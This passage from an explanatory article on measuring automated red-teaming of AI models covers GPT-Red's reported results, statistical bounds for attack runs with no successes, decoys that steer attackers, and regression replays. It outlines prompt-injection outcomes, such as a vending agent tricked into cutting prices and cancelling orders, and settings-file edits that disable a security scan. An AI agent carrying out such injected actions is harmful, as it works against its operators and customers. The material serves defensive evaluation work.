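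A refusal at the planning stage is easier to overlook than one during an attack. An attacker that refuses to write a message leaves a failed attempt in the log, but a planner that refuses a whole category may leave nothing there. The report could then list eight categories with good results, and readers wouldn't learn that the developer had meant to test ten. Comparing the log with a list of goals written before the test would reveal the missing categories.

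### What OpenAI claims for GPT-Red

OpenAI trained the attacker model GPT-Red mainly to write prompt injections, using about as much computing power as for some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement *GPT-Red* and the accompanying paper make three claims about the attacker's range.

| Claim | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| It works in new scenarios | In a replica of a public injection competition, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers | OpenAI says humans may still find kinds of attack or scenarios that GPT-Red misses |
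| It works on real systems | It got a live vending-machine agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item to sell at that price, and cancel a customer's order | It could practise on a simulation first |
| Its attacks are diverse | OpenAI's researchers read a selection of them | They give no count of techniques |

The diversity claim has some indirect support. In early experiments, an attacker trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many targets. Attacks found against one of nine models didn't always work on the other eight. The attacker was evidently adapting to each model, but this doesn't show how many techniques it can use or which ones it never tries.

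OpenAI does not claim complete coverage. The *GPT-Red* paper acknowledges less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and calls robustness "far from solved". OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red-teamers. It checks whether an attack is valid by testing whether the attacker edited only what a real adversary could edit, which doesn't measure steering.

According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are typed into the chat, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On several sets of planted injections kept out of training, including the strongest attacks and an entire field of work (coding), the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Planted and typed injections are different tests, and labelling errors account for some of the failures. Still, the 0.05% is good evidence that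 GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence that it would resist attackers whose methods it has never seen.

### No success in 300 attempts

Suppose an attacker makes 30 attempts on each of 10 goals, and none of the 300 succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, because an attacker that rarely succeeds can easily fail 300 times in a row.

If attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 1%. Statisticians conventionally rule out rates that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. When every attempt fails, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

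If steering affected 40% of the 300 attempts, removing those leaves 180 valid ones, and the bound rises to 3/180, or about 1.7%. This assumes that the steered attempts would have succeeded no more often than the others.

**Allow for similar attempts.** Eighteen valid attempts on one goal provide less information than one attempt on each of 18 goals, because a target that refuses a request once will probably refuse a similar one. The within-goal correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if attempts on the same goal are no more alike than attempts on different goals, and 1 if they all have the same result. A standard formula from survey research converts n attempts, with m on each goal, into an effective number of independent ones:

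effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, this is 180 / (1 + 17 × 0.2), or about 41. The bound is then 3/41, about 7%.

Most of the increase comes from the correlation. Even without steering, the 300 attempts would count as only 44. Running more attempts on the same ten goals barely helps, because the effective number of attempts can never exceed 10/0.2, or 50. If the tester instead had three valid attempts on each of 60 goals, the 180 attempts would count as about 129 and the bound would be 2.3%. When attempts on a goal resemble one another, adding goals lowers the bound more than adding attempts on the same goals.

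The value ρ = 0.2 is an assumption, and a run with no successes can't confirm it. The tester has to estimate ρ from runs on weaker targets and hope the estimate carries over. At ρ = 0.5, the bound would be about 15%. The formula is also approximate. A more detailed model gives about 4% if the goals differ gradually in difficulty, and close to 7% if most goals are impossible and a few are fairly easy. For the bound to be useful, the tested goals must also resemble the ones the reader cares about.

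The calculation also assumes that the final judge misses no real successes. If it catches only 80% of them, the 7% bound rises to about 9%.

The bound also applies to a single attempt. Even a 1% chance each time adds up to about 26% over 30 independent attempts.

### When steering hides the weak goals

Removing steered attempts is safe only if steering is unrelated to weakness. Suppose the target is weak on two of the ten goals, and without steering the attacker would succeed in three-quarters of its 60 attempts on them. The operator knows about these weaknesses and has placed convincing decoys there. The attacker is steered in all 60 of these attempts and in 60 of the 240 on the other goals. The tester removes all 120 steered attempts and finds no successes in the remaining 180.

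The valid attempts now fall on only eight goals, an average of 22.5 on each, so they count as about 34 independent attempts and the bound is about 9%. Without steering, however, the attacker would have succeeded in 45 of 300 attempts, or 15%. A larger allowance for correlation would raise the bound, but the tester can't work out from the valid attempts how large it should be. The only safe assumption is that all 120 steered attempts might have succeeded. The success rate could then be as high as 40% even before any allowance for chance, which is too high a bound to be useful.

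Counting valid attempts for each goal would reveal the problem here, because two goals have none. The count would not help if steering depended on the attacker's approach to a goal, as with Mantis, which plants its text only after a break-in. If a decoy appears whenever the attacker finds a promising approach, every goal may have plenty of valid attempts, all using approaches that don't work.

Even a bound from a run without steering applies only to the attacks this attacker would generate. In the AgentDojo tests, AutoPI broke a travel scenario with an injection written entirely in French, while none of the three rival attackers succeeded by switching languages. If an attacker never writes in French, even a million failed attempts give no evidence about French injections. The capability-gap study points to differences in strength as well, since the same target can look safe against a weak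 attacker and vulnerable to a strong one.

An attacker may also use a technique too rarely to reveal a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts in each. When the attacker had to use turn injection, which disguises planted text as a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. Allowing many attempts therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker will explore each technique properly.

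### Why a found failure is stronger evidence

These problems affect clean results far more than confirmed failures. If an independent check confirms that the target leaked a password, that finding holds even if the attacker made mistakes in other attempts. So the GreyZone run that exposed confidential merger details is sound evidence of a weakness on its own.

The best argument for automated testing is that the developer can investigate every failure it finds, even when an unreliable attacker wastes money and misses weaknesses. A verified failure shows that the weakness exists under the tested conditions, but not how common it is or how much harm it would cause.

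Repeated runs can also detect regressions, where an update brings back a fault or introduces a new one. If a saved attack failed against the last version and succeeds against the new one, the update probably made something worse. The tester should still repeat the attack on both versions to rule out chance.

A failed replay is harder to interpret. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Hacks Agents* that the weakness may be gone or the old attack may no longer fit. Their system therefore records why each attack works, what condition it depends on and what evidence would disprove the explanation. For example, a series of harmless-looking edits to a settings file can together remove a security scan. The tester can use the record to write a new attack on the same weakness instead of repeating the old edits.

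Mao and colleagues allowed one attempt on each new test case. Attacks built from these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other systems that reuse past discoveries. On one of the three benchmarks, the attacks published with the benchmark did slightly better than theirs. The method is promising for regression tests, but the experiments tested it on new cases and systems, not on successive updates of one product.

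Damianakis and Psounis also replayed old attacks against three added defences. Only 2.6% to 8.3% of the injections that had broken the unprotected model worked again. The researchers rightly treat these figures as a lower limit, because AutoPI had no chance to adapt to the defences. A developer who replays last month's attacks after an update and sees them all fail should be equally cautious.

### What to put in the report

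Readers can check a coverage claim only if the developer publishes the details behind it:

- **Target:** the exact version, its instructions and tools, and any defences that were active, including decoys.
- **Attacker and judges:** the exact models, settings and instructions. Even the name needs care, since the Dreadnode paper lists its attacker as Kimi K2, while Help Net Security calls it Kimi 2.5.
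- **Goals:** the full list written before the test, with any that the planner or attacker refused.
- **Techniques:** the list the attacker worked from, which techniques a reader or judge actually found in its messages, and which ones worked.
- **Attempts:** the numbers started, completed and valid for each goal, with the reason for every exclusion.
- **Budget:** the number of turns and tries allowed, and the rule for stopping.
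- **Scoring:** what counted as a success, who or what checked it, and the judge's error rates on this run.
- **System check:** how many planted weaknesses the red-teaming system found, with and without decoys.
- **Uncertainty:** the upper bound, the within-goal correlation behind it, and how the tester handled steered attempts.

Some of these details could help real attackers, so a developer may want to give the most sensitive ones only to an independent reviewer.

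Suppose the developer of the shop's assistant ran the test with no success in 300 attempts and wrote:

> We tested our assistant with 300 automated attacks across ten risk areas and 12 techniques. It resisted every one.

A version that matches the evidence would be:

> Our attacker made 300 attempts to achieve ten harmful goals, with up to eight turns per attempt. We found no successes. We excluded 120 attempts because the attacker drifted or accepted a false answer, which left 180 valid attempts, with 15 to 21 for each goal. We instructed the attacker to use 12 techniques, and nine appeared in the valid attempts. If the excluded attempts were no more likely to succeed than the rest, we estimate that this attacker succeeds in less than about 7% of attempts on similar goals. This estimate assumes a within-goal correlation of 0.2. In a separate trial, the same system found 24 of 40 planted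 weaknesses, and only 10 of 40 when the target also sent decoys. We have not tested stronger attackers or longer conversations.
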